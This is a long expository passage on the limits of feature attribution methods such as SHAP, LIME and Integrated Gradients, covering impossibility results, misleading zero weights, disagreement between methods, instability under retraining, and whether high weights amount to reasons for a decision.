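Amoukou and Brunel regard such weights as a basic failure of Shapley explanations. The 0.075 does explain why this applicant's score differs from the average of all applicants, some of whom the lender judges by their savings, but it misleads a reader who wants to know what mattered for an employee. Comparing the applicant only with other employees reduces the weight to zero, but the analyst has to know in advance that the model treats the two groups differently.

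Their own method finds such groups automatically. It measures how much worse the prediction for each case becomes when a model is trained without a given feature, groups cases with similar results, and assigns each case its group's average. This requires the true outcomes and, for every feature, another model trained without it. The result describes how useful a feature is for predicting outcomes in a group, but doesn't explain why one model gave one person a particular score.

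Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, also object that a reference distribution covering the whole dataset can hide what a model does near the case. They draw replacement values from a bell curve of adjustable width, centred on the case's own values. They then measure how much the output's variance falls when a feature is fixed, and use the Shapley formula to divide that reduction among the features. They don't use the change in the average output, as SHAP does, because increases and decreases around the case would tend to cancel.

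For a linear model with independent draws, each weight is the squared coefficient times the variance of the replacement values. In the example with income and debt, if the two amounts vary equally, debt gets four times the weight of income. This holds for every applicant, even one with no debt, because the width of the bell curve doesn't depend on the applicant. The weights also no longer show whether a feature helped or hurt. They measure how sensitive the score is to each feature near the case, so a refused applicant who asks what set them apart from successful ones would still need a reference group.

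## What the sign and size of a weight allow a reader to infer

Readers of a list of weights usually draw one of three conclusions: that raising a feature with a positive weight would raise the output, that a feature with zero weight doesn't matter, or that a feature with a larger weight matters more. All three can be false even when the analyst has calculated every weight exactly and chosen the reference carefully.

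### One feature and one reference value

Suppose a model predicts how well a patient does on *x* units of a drug, using the formula

*f*(*x*) = −(*x* − 3)².

The best dose is 3, and the predicted outcome gets worse on either side of it. The reference is a dose of 0, where the output is −9. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its weight to equal the whole difference between the output and −9, so every complete method gives the same weight at any given dose.

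| Dose | Output | Weight | Slope at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | +5 | +4 |
| 3 | 0 | +9 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | +8 | −2 |
| 6 | −9 | 0 | −6 |

At a dose of 4 the weight is +8, yet a slightly higher dose lowers the prediction. At a dose of 6 the weight is zero because the prediction is the same as with no drug, even though the prediction is falling faster there than at any other dose in the table. The weight is largest at a dose of 3, where a small change in dose barely changes the prediction.

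All of these weights are correct. The +8 means that the model predicts a result 8 points better on 4 units than on none. A doctor considering an increase from 4 units to 5 can't infer the effect of that increase from this weight.

The sign can mislead in a linear model too. The lender's score from the comparison of reference groups is 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant who owes 10 when the average is 15 gets a weight of −0.02 × (10 − 15) = +0.10 for debt. The weight is positive because the debt is below average, even though more debt would lower the score. In a linear model, the reader can recover the coefficient by dividing the weight by the applicant's distance from the average, which here gives 0.10 / −5 = −0.02. For the drug model at a dose of 4, the same division gives 8 / 4 = 2, which is the average slope between 0 and 4, but the slope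 at 4 is negative.

### Two models with the same weights

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the problem extends well beyond a single curve. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives the sum the same weights that it would give those functions on their own. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients qualify. Integrated Gradients adds up a neural network's gradients along a path from a reference input to the case.

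The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, one in which a model's behaviour near the case the reader is asking about hardly limits its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the reference extends beyond the neighbourhood of that case.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's inference as a hypothesis test. The reader wants to know which of two statements is true near the case, for example whether the output rises or falls with the dose, and applies some rule to the weights to decide. The rule's sensitivity is the chance that it gives "rises" when the output does rise, and its specificity is the chance that it gives "falls" when the output falls, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the weights and answers "rises" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity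 of 70% and a specificity of 30%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the weights can raise the sum of sensitivity and specificity above 100%, which is the same sum that random guessing gives.

The proof constructs pairs of models that have the same weights but behave differently near the case. In the drug model, we can do this by replacing the curve between doses of 3 and 5 with three straight lines, which go down from 0 to −2 at a dose of 3.5, up to 0 at 4.5, and down to −4 at 5. The new curve still passes through −1 at a dose of 4, and the output at 0 is still −9, so the weight is still +8. But a dose slightly above 4 now raises the prediction instead of lowering it. A rule that uses only the weight to infer the direction of this change can't distinguish the two models, so if it is right about one with probability *p*, it is right about the other with probability 1 − *p*.

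If the reference is a population instead of a single dose, changing the curve near the case may also shift the average output. Changing the curve outside that neighbourhood can cancel the shift, but only if the reference population extends that far. With several features, linearity allows the same adjustment for each feature in turn, until the two models have identical lists of feature weights.

The construction does not work when the reference is very close to the case. With a reference dose of 3.9, where the original model's output is −0.81, the dose of 4 gets a weight of −0.19. Dividing that weight by the 0.1 difference in dose gives −1.9, nearly the true slope.

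### Does the worst case matter in practice?

The theorem concerns the worst case. A zigzag would be unexpected in a drug model, and training does not select for models on which SHAP fails. Bilodeau and colleagues also have an average-case result, in which the sign inferred from the weight is wrong at least a quarter of the time. That average depends on the collection of models used to calculate it, however, and a bank's credit model isn't a random draw from any such collection.

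The experiments on eight datasets are better evidence about ordinary models. In them, complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing. These results don't show how misleading the weights are for a particular model, but they suggest that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in practice.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradients, because they aren't complete. At a dose of 4 the drug model's gradient is −2, so a reader can correctly infer that a tiny increase in dose would lower the prediction. This inference holds only for tiny changes. At a dose of 1 the gradient is +4, yet raising the dose from 1 to 6 would lower the prediction from −4 to −9. A decision tree's output moves in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't help a reader predict the effect of any change large enough to matter.

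Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. The analyst first states what she wants to know, such as whether raising the dose by up to half a unit improves the prediction, and then runs the model on many doses in that range. At 4.5 the original drug model returns −2.25 and the redrawn one returns 0, so one query distinguishes two models that no complete method can tell apart by their weights at 4. They found that direct querying can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

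The reported requirement is about 20,000 evaluations of the model. This is close to the roughly 18,400 draws that the sampling formula for QII requires to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. For most models, this takes little compute. The harder part is that the analyst must choose the question beforehand, while people use a list of weights to answer many questions that nobody wrote down.

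### Zero weights across a whole dataset

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every possible record in the population even though the model depends on it. This can happen when the analyst draws replacement values independently, as the usual code does. In that case, it is unsound to average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with small averages, as scientists often do.

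The original example uses data spread around a ring, but four records are enough. Suppose a dataset with two features, *a* and *b*, contains (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. The model returns *a* if *b* is 0, and −3*a* otherwise, so its average output is 0. For the record (1, 0), the weight of *a* comes from two orders of the features.

- *a* first: *b* is 0 half the time and ±1 the other half, so the expected output is (1 − 3) / 2 = −1, and *a* adds −1.
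- *b* first: with *b* = 0 and a random *a*, the expected output is 0. Setting *a* to 1 raises it to 1, so *a* adds +1.

The average is zero. The record (−1, 0) gives zero in the same way, and in the remaining records *a* is 0 and adds nothing in either order. So *a* gets a weight of zero in every record, and *b* gets the whole attribution. Yet the model returns 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (−1, 0), which differ only in *a*, so an analyst who discarded *a* could not tell them apart.

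The cancellation depends on combinations such as (1, 1), which are used in the calculation but don't appear in the dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is also zero on all of these combinations, the analyst can safely discard the feature. They suggest shuffling each column separately before calculating the values. In the example, shuffling would produce the record (1, 1), where *a* has a weight of −2, revealing the dependence on *a*.

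A similar guarantee has been proved for Kernel SHAP. If a feature's average over shuffled data is small, removing the feature has only a small effect, even if Kernel SHAP has approximated the true Shapley values poorly. The counterexamples were constructed deliberately, using a linear program, so they don't show how often real studies have discarded a useful feature. Still, shuffling the columns takes only a few lines of code, so there is little reason not to do it.

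### A feature that settles the output and scores zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make a separate criticism based on logic. They ask which features guarantee the output. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

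*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a two-feature model to show how far SHAP can depart from this. The model's outputs are as follows.

| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1 = 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Feature 1 = 1** | 1 | 1 |

In the case to be explained, both features are 1 and the output is 1. Feature 1 alone is enough to guarantee that output, since the output is 1 in the whole bottom row. Feature 2 is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75, and the SHAP calculation is as follows:

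- Feature 1 first: the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1, so feature 1 adds 0.25. Feature 2 then adds 0.
- Feature 2 first: the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1.25, so feature 2 adds 0.50. Feature 1 then brings it down to 1, adding −0.25.

Feature 1 gets a weight of (0.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 0, and feature 2 gets (0 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.25. A list of the features with nonzero weights would therefore include only feature 2, which makes no difference to this case.

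Amoukou and Brunel attribute such zeros to SHAP's use of changes in the expected output, which can go up or down when another feature becomes known, so a feature's contributions can cancel. Contributions to explained variance can't cancel, because explained variance never falls as features are added, but they also have no sign. Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity among the field's axioms, which requires a nonzero weight for any feature that changes the prediction. This example fails that condition because feature 1 changes the prediction but gets a weight of zero.

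This problem with SHAP also occurs outside this example, whose numbers look contrived. Marques-Silva and Huang had already found it in a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, where the one irrelevant feature gets the largest weight in absolute size. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

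These proofs show that bad cases exist. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) instead looks for them in classifiers trained on datasets, and counts the predictions for which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one. The weights were better on one dataset, parity5+5, where only one feature is irrelevant and it scores lower than several of the relevant ones.

The age-and-income classifier also contains a mild case. An old applicant with a low income would be refused at any age, so age is irrelevant to the refusal. Its SHAP weight is still +0.10, because being old helps when income is unknown. Létoffé and colleagues call a SHAP score "misleading" if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one, so the +0.10 is misleading by their definition. Someone who wants to know how this applicant compares with the average can reject that definition. Reading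 feature 1's zero as "no importance" is much harder to defend, though most people would read it that way.

A single combination of feature values, even one that is rare or impossible in practice, is enough to break a guarantee and make another feature relevant. A feature that matters in one combination out of a million counts as relevant, just like one that matters in half of them.

### Scores built on guarantees

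Critics could object that the early papers' counterexamples use only one of several definitions of Shapley values. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers by pointing to the vast number of counterexamples, which doesn't really address the objection. The 2026 paper gives a better answer by accepting Shapley's formula, arguing that the fault lies in the game to which SHAP applies it, and proposing another game. In the new game, a set of features is worth 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues call the resulting Shapley values corrected SHAP scores.

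In the two-feature model, feature 1 alone has a value of 1, feature 2 alone has a value of 0, and both together have a value of 1. Feature 1 therefore scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

| Applicant | Decision | SHAP: age, income | Corrected: age, income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | yes | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Old, low income | no | 0.10, −0.30 | 0, 1 |
| Young, high income | no | −0.35, 0.15 | 1, 0 |
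| Young, low income | no | −0.10, −0.10 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, so a reader can trust a zero. The scores also don't depend on how common old age or high incomes are. But they have no sign, and they don't show whether a decision required both features or whether either one was enough. The approved applicant in the top row of the table needed both old age and a high income. In the bottom row, either youth or a low income was enough for the refusal, yet both applicants get the same pair of scores.

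For complex models, checking whether a set of features guarantees the prediction can take too long. Létoffé and colleagues describe a tool, nuSHAP, that can instead check the set against a sample of records. The set passes if every sampled record that shares those values with the case gets the same prediction. This is fast, but it weakens the guarantee. If the applicant's exact income appears nowhere else in the sample, income alone passes automatically, and so does any other feature with a unique value. Conditional replacement has the same problem with continuous measurements.

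Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap between the top five features that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the first three. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the small iris dataset, 0.37 for a logistic regression on the "adult" census data, and 0.05 for boosted trees on another dataset. It was 0.00 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits, though with hundreds of pixels to choose from, two methods could easily pick different top fives that are equally good. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which is too strong for the iris result but fair for most of the others. The comparison shows that the choice of game strongly affects the ranking, but not which ranking serves a reader better, because its only standard of correctness is the one nuSHAP was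 built to meet.

### Inferences that survive

A nonzero weight proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, provided the analyst draws replacement values independently and calculates the weights exactly. This follows from the dummy axiom and is the one conclusion, besides the total that completeness fixes, that holds for any model. Under conditional replacement, a feature the model doesn't use can also get a nonzero weight, as the moving company's lifting entry did.

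Inferring anything further requires knowledge about the model that the list doesn't supply. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with a class of models known to include the one being explained, and keep only those that give the same prediction for the case. Then they remove the models that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step leaves a less complex group, meaning one less able to fit random labels.

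For a linear model, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the prediction and the slopes together determine the whole formula. If the model also has tiny but steep wiggles, the slope at any one point reflects only the local wiggle, and a reader cannot infer the general trend from the gradient. SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general.

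Counterfactual explanations are also uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, but they become informative once there is a limit on how fast its output can change. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such limits or provide explanations that they can guarantee throughout a region around the case. With such a guarantee, a reader could rule out the zigzag in the drug model and trust the slope at 4 for a step of a known size.

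They suspect that any model with useful explanations for every case must already be simple. Their results support this for the methods they studied, but they judge an explanation by whether it narrows down the model as a whole, and a reader may need much less. In the arrest data, the weight for race in Mr. Z's report was enough to show that the classifier used race, whether or not the decision forest was simple.

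## Whether the top features stay the same across runs, methods and models

Race came first in Mr. Z's report. An auditor relying on that ranking would want to know whether race would still come first if the analyst reran the calculation, used another method, retrained the classifier or slightly changed Mr. Z's record. Some changes in the ranking are errors, while others correctly reflect a difference between two models or two questions.

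### Random sampling

LIME fits its surrogate to randomly altered copies of the case, so two runs on the same case and model can select different features. To measure this, researchers repeat the method with everything else fixed and count how often each feature is selected. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues ran LIME 100 times per case. For one message about cryptography, it selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time.

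The results were worse on artificial data, in which a decision tree divided the cases into six groups and three of eight features determined the label within each group. LIME's choices varied from run to run. In three of the groups, it also tended to select the features that define the groups instead of the ones that determine the label within them. Repeating the runs can't correct this tendency, but in one of the three groups LIME selected the right features when it sampled ten times closer to the case.

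Zhang and colleagues consider LIME's explanations of a model of reoffending risk trustworthy, partly because the top features hardly varied between runs. This stability shows only that the random error was small. A method can consistently rank the wrong features highest, as their artificial data illustrate.

The simplest remedy for random error is to use more samples, though halving the error usually takes four times as many. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), three independent researchers, tested this for Kernel SHAP in a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*. They took one neural network trained on breast cancer data with 30 features and calculated the weights 20 times, each time with different random reference records. They then ranked the features by average absolute weight, and counted the order of two features as unstable if it reversed more than 10% of the time. This was true of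 11% of the 435 pairs with 50 reference records, and 4% with 200. Lists for single cases are probably noisier, because averaging over many cases cancels some of the error.

Another remedy is to calculate confidence intervals and rank two features only if their intervals don't overlap. When Caraker and colleagues tried this on strongly correlated features, the method rarely reversed the pairs it ranked, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

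### Small changes in the case

An analyst can test how much the top features depend on the exact details of a case by altering it slightly and comparing the lists from before and after. Zhang and colleagues cite Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who produced very different explanations for inputs that people can't tell apart and that a neural network labels identically. Zhang and colleagues also cite Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who found that LIME can be stable on linear models but is not always stable on nonlinear ones.

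Even for a linear model, LIME's default bins can make a feature's weight change sharply when its value barely changes. In the earlier example, a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and divided into four bins. A value of 0.1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, where LIME's weight is 3.33 times the feature's slope. A value of −0.1 falls in the bin from −5 to 0, where the weight is −3.33 times the slope, because that bin averages −2.5 and the other three average 0.83. With a slope of 1, moving from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the model's output by only 0.2, but LIME's weight changes from 3.33 to −3.33. The SHAP weight would change from 0.1 to −0.1.

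The list of top features should sometimes change abruptly. If a lender's model scores employees on income and self-employed people on savings, changing an applicant's status from employed to self-employed should replace income with savings in the list.

Differences in a feature's weight between unrelated cases are not evidence of instability. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports that in a model of loan defaults, income's weight had its more common sign for only 53% of applicants, and treats this as evidence of instability. But an income weight measured against an average normally has one sign for people who earn more than the average and the other for people who earn less, so a perfectly stable method could produce the same split.

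### The choice of method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the best-known account of how explanation methods conflict. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They typically looked at the top five to ten features, and most cared about which features appeared, in what order and with what signs. All but one thought the sizes of the weights could not be compared across methods.

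The interviews led to four measures for comparing top-feature lists. Suppose one method lists income (+), debt (−) and age (+), in that order, and another lists income (+), age (+) and debt (+).

| Measure | Share of the top features that match in | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | presence on both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | presence and position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | presence and sign | 2/3 |
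| Signed rank agreement | presence, position and sign | 1/3 |

Two further measures compare the order of any features the user selects.

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. On the news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both assigned weights to patches, had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. Two gradient-based methods that assigned weights to single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

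The fairly high feature agreement on the data about criminal defendants is weak evidence that the lists agree, because each list contained five of only seven features. Any two lists had to share at least three features, and two random lists would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average.

In a later online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

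Recent studies still find that attribution methods disagree, mostly about the order of features. In the loan model, Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. The correlation between their rankings was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few features, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) tested whether top features affect the models' predictions by replacing each model's top five with average values. This changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points for SHAP's features and 16.3 for LIME's, compared with 4.7 for five random features. So both methods can find features that the models rely on even when their rankings differ.

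A common reply to the disagreement problem is that the methods measure different things, so their lists of top features should differ. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods remove features and how they count interactions, and looks for groups of cases where the methods agree.

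The age-and-income classifier supports this reply. For the old, low-income applicant, age has a weight of zero in unary QII, +0.10 in SHAP, and between +0.12 and +0.50 in LIME, depending on the kernel width. All of these weights are correct. The zero means that changing the applicant's age alone would not reverse the refusal, while the +0.10 is age's share of the difference from the average applicant.

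Attribution methods can produce different lists of top features because they measure different things, but that explanation helps only readers who know what each list measures, and a heading such as "top factors" doesn't tell them. It also doesn't apply to Tree SHAP and Kernel SHAP when both explain the same output with the same reference and the same way of replacing features. Both then estimate the same quantity, so if their results differ, at least one estimate is wrong.

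If the methods measure different things, agreement between them also needs careful interpretation. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement among Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME as a practical indicator of robustness. Agreement between the two SHAP methods mostly shows that the sampling worked. Agreement with LIME is more informative because it shows that a conclusion holds under two different definitions of a weight. Pratama and Tseng average rescaled SHAP and LIME scores into one ranking, but it is hard to say what that average measures.

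### Retraining and near-copies

Training usually involves random choices, such as which records each decision tree uses, so retraining on the same data can produce a different model. The effect on a list can be large when two features are almost copies of each other. Suppose a lender's file has one income figure from the application form and another from bank records. Three training runs produce these models, with all amounts in thousands of pounds:

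- Model A: 0.01 × declared income − 0.02 × debt
- Model B: 0.01 × bank income − 0.02 × debt
- Model C: 0.005 × declared income + 0.005 × bank income − 0.02 × debt

Declared income and income in the bank records both average 60 across all applicants, and debt averages 15. One applicant declares an income of 40, has 41 in the bank records and owes 22. Independent replacement gives the following weights.

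| Model | Score | Declared income | Bank income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.040 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.14 |
| B | −0.030 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| C | −0.035 | −0.10 | −0.095 | −0.14 |

All three models refuse the loan at a threshold of 0.25, and their scores are nearly the same. But the top feature is declared income for Model A, bank income for Model B and debt for Model C. Each list is faithful to its model. Someone who saw only Model C's top feature might conclude that debt mattered more than income, although the two income weights add up to −0.195.

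Conditional replacement splits the credit among near-copies. If debt is unrelated to income, each income column would get about −0.10 under every model. The lists would then be nearly identical, but Model A's would include a column the model never uses.

Researchers measure this effect by retraining a model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Some rankings hardly change. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports that SHAP rankings from models retrained on elite football data had an average correlation of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) reports on 100 models of credit card default. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four, but features in the middle of the ranking varied more in position.

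Balfaqih and Arief found larger changes in models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air. They trained each type of model 100 times, calculated SHAP weights for the first 20 runs and compared the top five features for every pair of those runs. Their measure divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists, so two lists that share four of five score 0.67. The average was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests, but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks. Between different types of model, it was 0.44, although all had accuracies between 83% and 87%. The runs also used different training and test records, so the random seed was not the only cause of the changes.

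*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models of different types that make the same predictions and finds that their SHAP weights can still differ. The attribution method also affects stability. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues found that retraining made 41% of feature pairs unstable under Tree SHAP and 91% under permutation importance. This fits the argument of *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) that stability can't be a property of the model alone.

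### Why no ranking can satisfy every model

Caraker and colleagues turn the near-copy problem into a theorem about collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated with one another. It concerns global rankings, which order features by their average absolute weight over many cases. They define three properties:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
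- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides the order of every pair, without ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP weights.)

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce two models that put a pair of features in opposite orders. For example, a faithful ranking must put declared income above bank income for Model A and below it for Model B. But a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied.

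The preprint's proof is a few lines long, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. They argue that the proof's assumption holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data and a partly random training procedure treats them alike. Each order should then occur about half the time. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models.

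Correlation alone doesn't make two features swap ranks when a model is retrained. In a set of real loan data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, and retraining never reversed their order. The claim in the preprint's introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of 77 public datasets is too broad, because the survey counted a dataset as unstable if any correlated pair changed order more than 10% of the time, even near the bottom of the ranking.

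Caraker and colleagues argue that lists for individual cases are at least as unstable on average, though their argument needs an additional independence assumption. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the top feature for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants depended on which of 25 retrained models the analyst used.

Their solution, called DASH, gives up the requirement to rank every pair. The analyst trains *M* models, often 25, and averages each feature's absolute weights across them. To decide whether two features are tied, she calculates the difference between their weights in each model and then

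*Z* = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √*M*).

If *Z* is below 1.96, she reports a tie. On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals between correlated features from 16–19% to 3–4%. The closest pair in the breast cancer data still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models, and never with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because the experiment had only 50 models to draw from and the preprint's own formula requires about 120.

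A more basic objection is that the applicant's refusal was based on one model, while the average describes what training tends to produce. Averaging the signed weights of Models A, B and C gives −0.10 for declared income, −0.095 for bank income and −0.14 for debt. If the lender used Model A, the average gives weight to a column that had no part in the decision. Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend using that model's own weights, with a warning about instability.

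They also suggest reporting correlated features as a group, which suits the refused applicant better. The two income columns together have a weight of −0.20, −0.19 or −0.195, depending on the model, so income ranks first in all three. The grouped list is faithful to each model and omits only the order of the two income columns.

### Cutting the list to *K* features

Showing only the top *K* features can make a small change in the weights look as if the reasons for the prediction have changed. Suppose the fifth and sixth features have true weights of 0.10 and 0.09, and sampling adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sixth feature will outrank the fifth in about 36% of runs. Using four times as many samples reduces this only to 24%. In those runs, a reader of a five-feature list sees one feature replaced by another, although their true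 weights are almost equal.

Cutting the list to the top features can also hide instability that doesn't matter. In the freight study, the rankings of all 47 features were less stable for the tree-based models than for logistic regression, because the many features with weights near zero kept changing rank. But the tree-based models' top five features were more stable than those of any other model.

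A list of only the top features may leave out many small weights that together make up a large share of the total attribution. Pratama and Tseng report that the top five features in their loan model accounted for 67.4% of the total, and that it took eight to reach 80%. What the list leaves out also depends on how the developer stores the data. The freight data use a separate column for each of 38 destination countries, so destination could matter a great deal to a model without any single country reaching the top five.

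The choice of *K* also affects how stable a method appears. Two random lists of *K* features out of *n* share *K*²/*n* features on average, which is 3.6 for five of seven features and 0.5 for five of 47. Feature agreement necessarily reaches 1 once the lists include every feature, but Krishna and colleagues found that rank agreement on the defendant data fell as *K* increased. *Local MDI+* (2025) avoids relying on a single cut-off by counting, for each case, how many different features appear in the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across five retrained random forests.

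A list of top features could include both features when the last place is nearly tied, instead of stopping at a fixed number. It could also end with the sum of the remaining weights, which is easy to calculate for SHAP because of completeness. LIME gives weights only to the *K* features on its list, so it has no remainder to report.

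## Whether a heavily weighted feature is a reason for the decision

A heavily weighted feature is a reason for the decision in only some senses of the word "reason". An applicant who is refused and sees "income" at the top of the list will normally conclude that low income was the reason, which can be a mistake even if the list is faithful and stable.

Philosophers distinguish reasons that explain an action from reasons that justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of Galahad, who is sticking pins in a Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and an acquaintance has persuaded him that this will destroy them. These facts explain his action but don't justify it. The encyclopedia's later entry on the subject describes justifying reasons as those that favour an action in the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer, and motivating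 reasons as those that the person acting takes to favour the action and is guided by.

An explanation can give a cause without mentioning anyone's motives. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the example of Aruna, whose illness keeps her from collecting a friend from the airport. The illness caused her absence, but it wasn't a consideration she acted on. An attribution weight likewise describes what produced an output, whether or not anyone had that cause in mind.

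What causes the outcome in the world is a separate question. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and calls the term misleading. The following example of a refused loan shows the difference.

| Question | Possible answer | How to find out |
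|---|---|---|
| What did the output depend on? | The income entry | Change the entry and run the model again |
| What guided the lender? | A wish to avoid losses | Ask the staff and read the lender's records |
| What counts in favour of refusing? | The applicant would probably default | Check how similar applicants repaid, and judge whether the basis is fair |
| What makes people default? | Losing a job | Study borrowers |

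### From a weight to a reason

Someone who reads the top feature as the reason for a decision relies on an argument like this one:

1. A large weight shows that the output depended on the feature.
2. What the output depended on is what the model decided on.
3. What the model decided on is a reason for the decision.

The argument is easy to accept because each line sounds like a restatement of the one before. If "reason" means only "part of the explanation", the conclusion adds little to the first line. But an applicant deciding whether to contest a refusal wants to know if the lender had a good reason, and a conclusion about good reasons needs much more support.

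### When several features would have been enough

A large weight often shows that the output depended on the feature. In the moving-company example from Datta and colleagues, changing the gender entry changes the decisions of a model that hires only men. But this inference can fail for an individual when features act together.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least two of three warning signs: a missed payment, a new job and high debt. Each sign is present in half of all applicants, independently of the other two, so the lender refuses half of all applicants. The SHAP weights towards refusal for two applicants are as follows.

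| Signs the applicant has | Missed payment | New job | High debt | Would clearing the missed payment reverse the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, new job | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.17 | yes |
| All three | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 | no |

The applicant with all three signs would still be refused without the missed payment, because the other two signs are enough. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The weight of +0.17 is the missed payment's correct share of the difference between this applicant's certain refusal and the average applicant's even odds, but it doesn't show that the refusal depended on the missed payment.

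For the applicant with two signs, the refusal depended on each sign, because neither would have led to a refusal without the other. But the natural way to give the reason is "you had two warning signs", and the list splits this into two separate items.

### Snow and the word "women's"

Even when an output depends on an input, a reader may describe that input wrongly. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes the LIME paper's example of a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME's explanation highlighted patches of snow, which happened to appear with wolves in the training photographs.

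Readers call those patches "snow", but they are also white, bright and smooth, and LIME would highlight the same pixels whichever of these properties the classifier responded to. Testing it on pictures of white sand or dirty slush might show which property matters, but only if someone thinks to run that test. Fleisher adds that neural networks often track features that are too complex for people to understand. In that case, no ordinary word for the highlighted patch would correctly describe what the classifier responded to.

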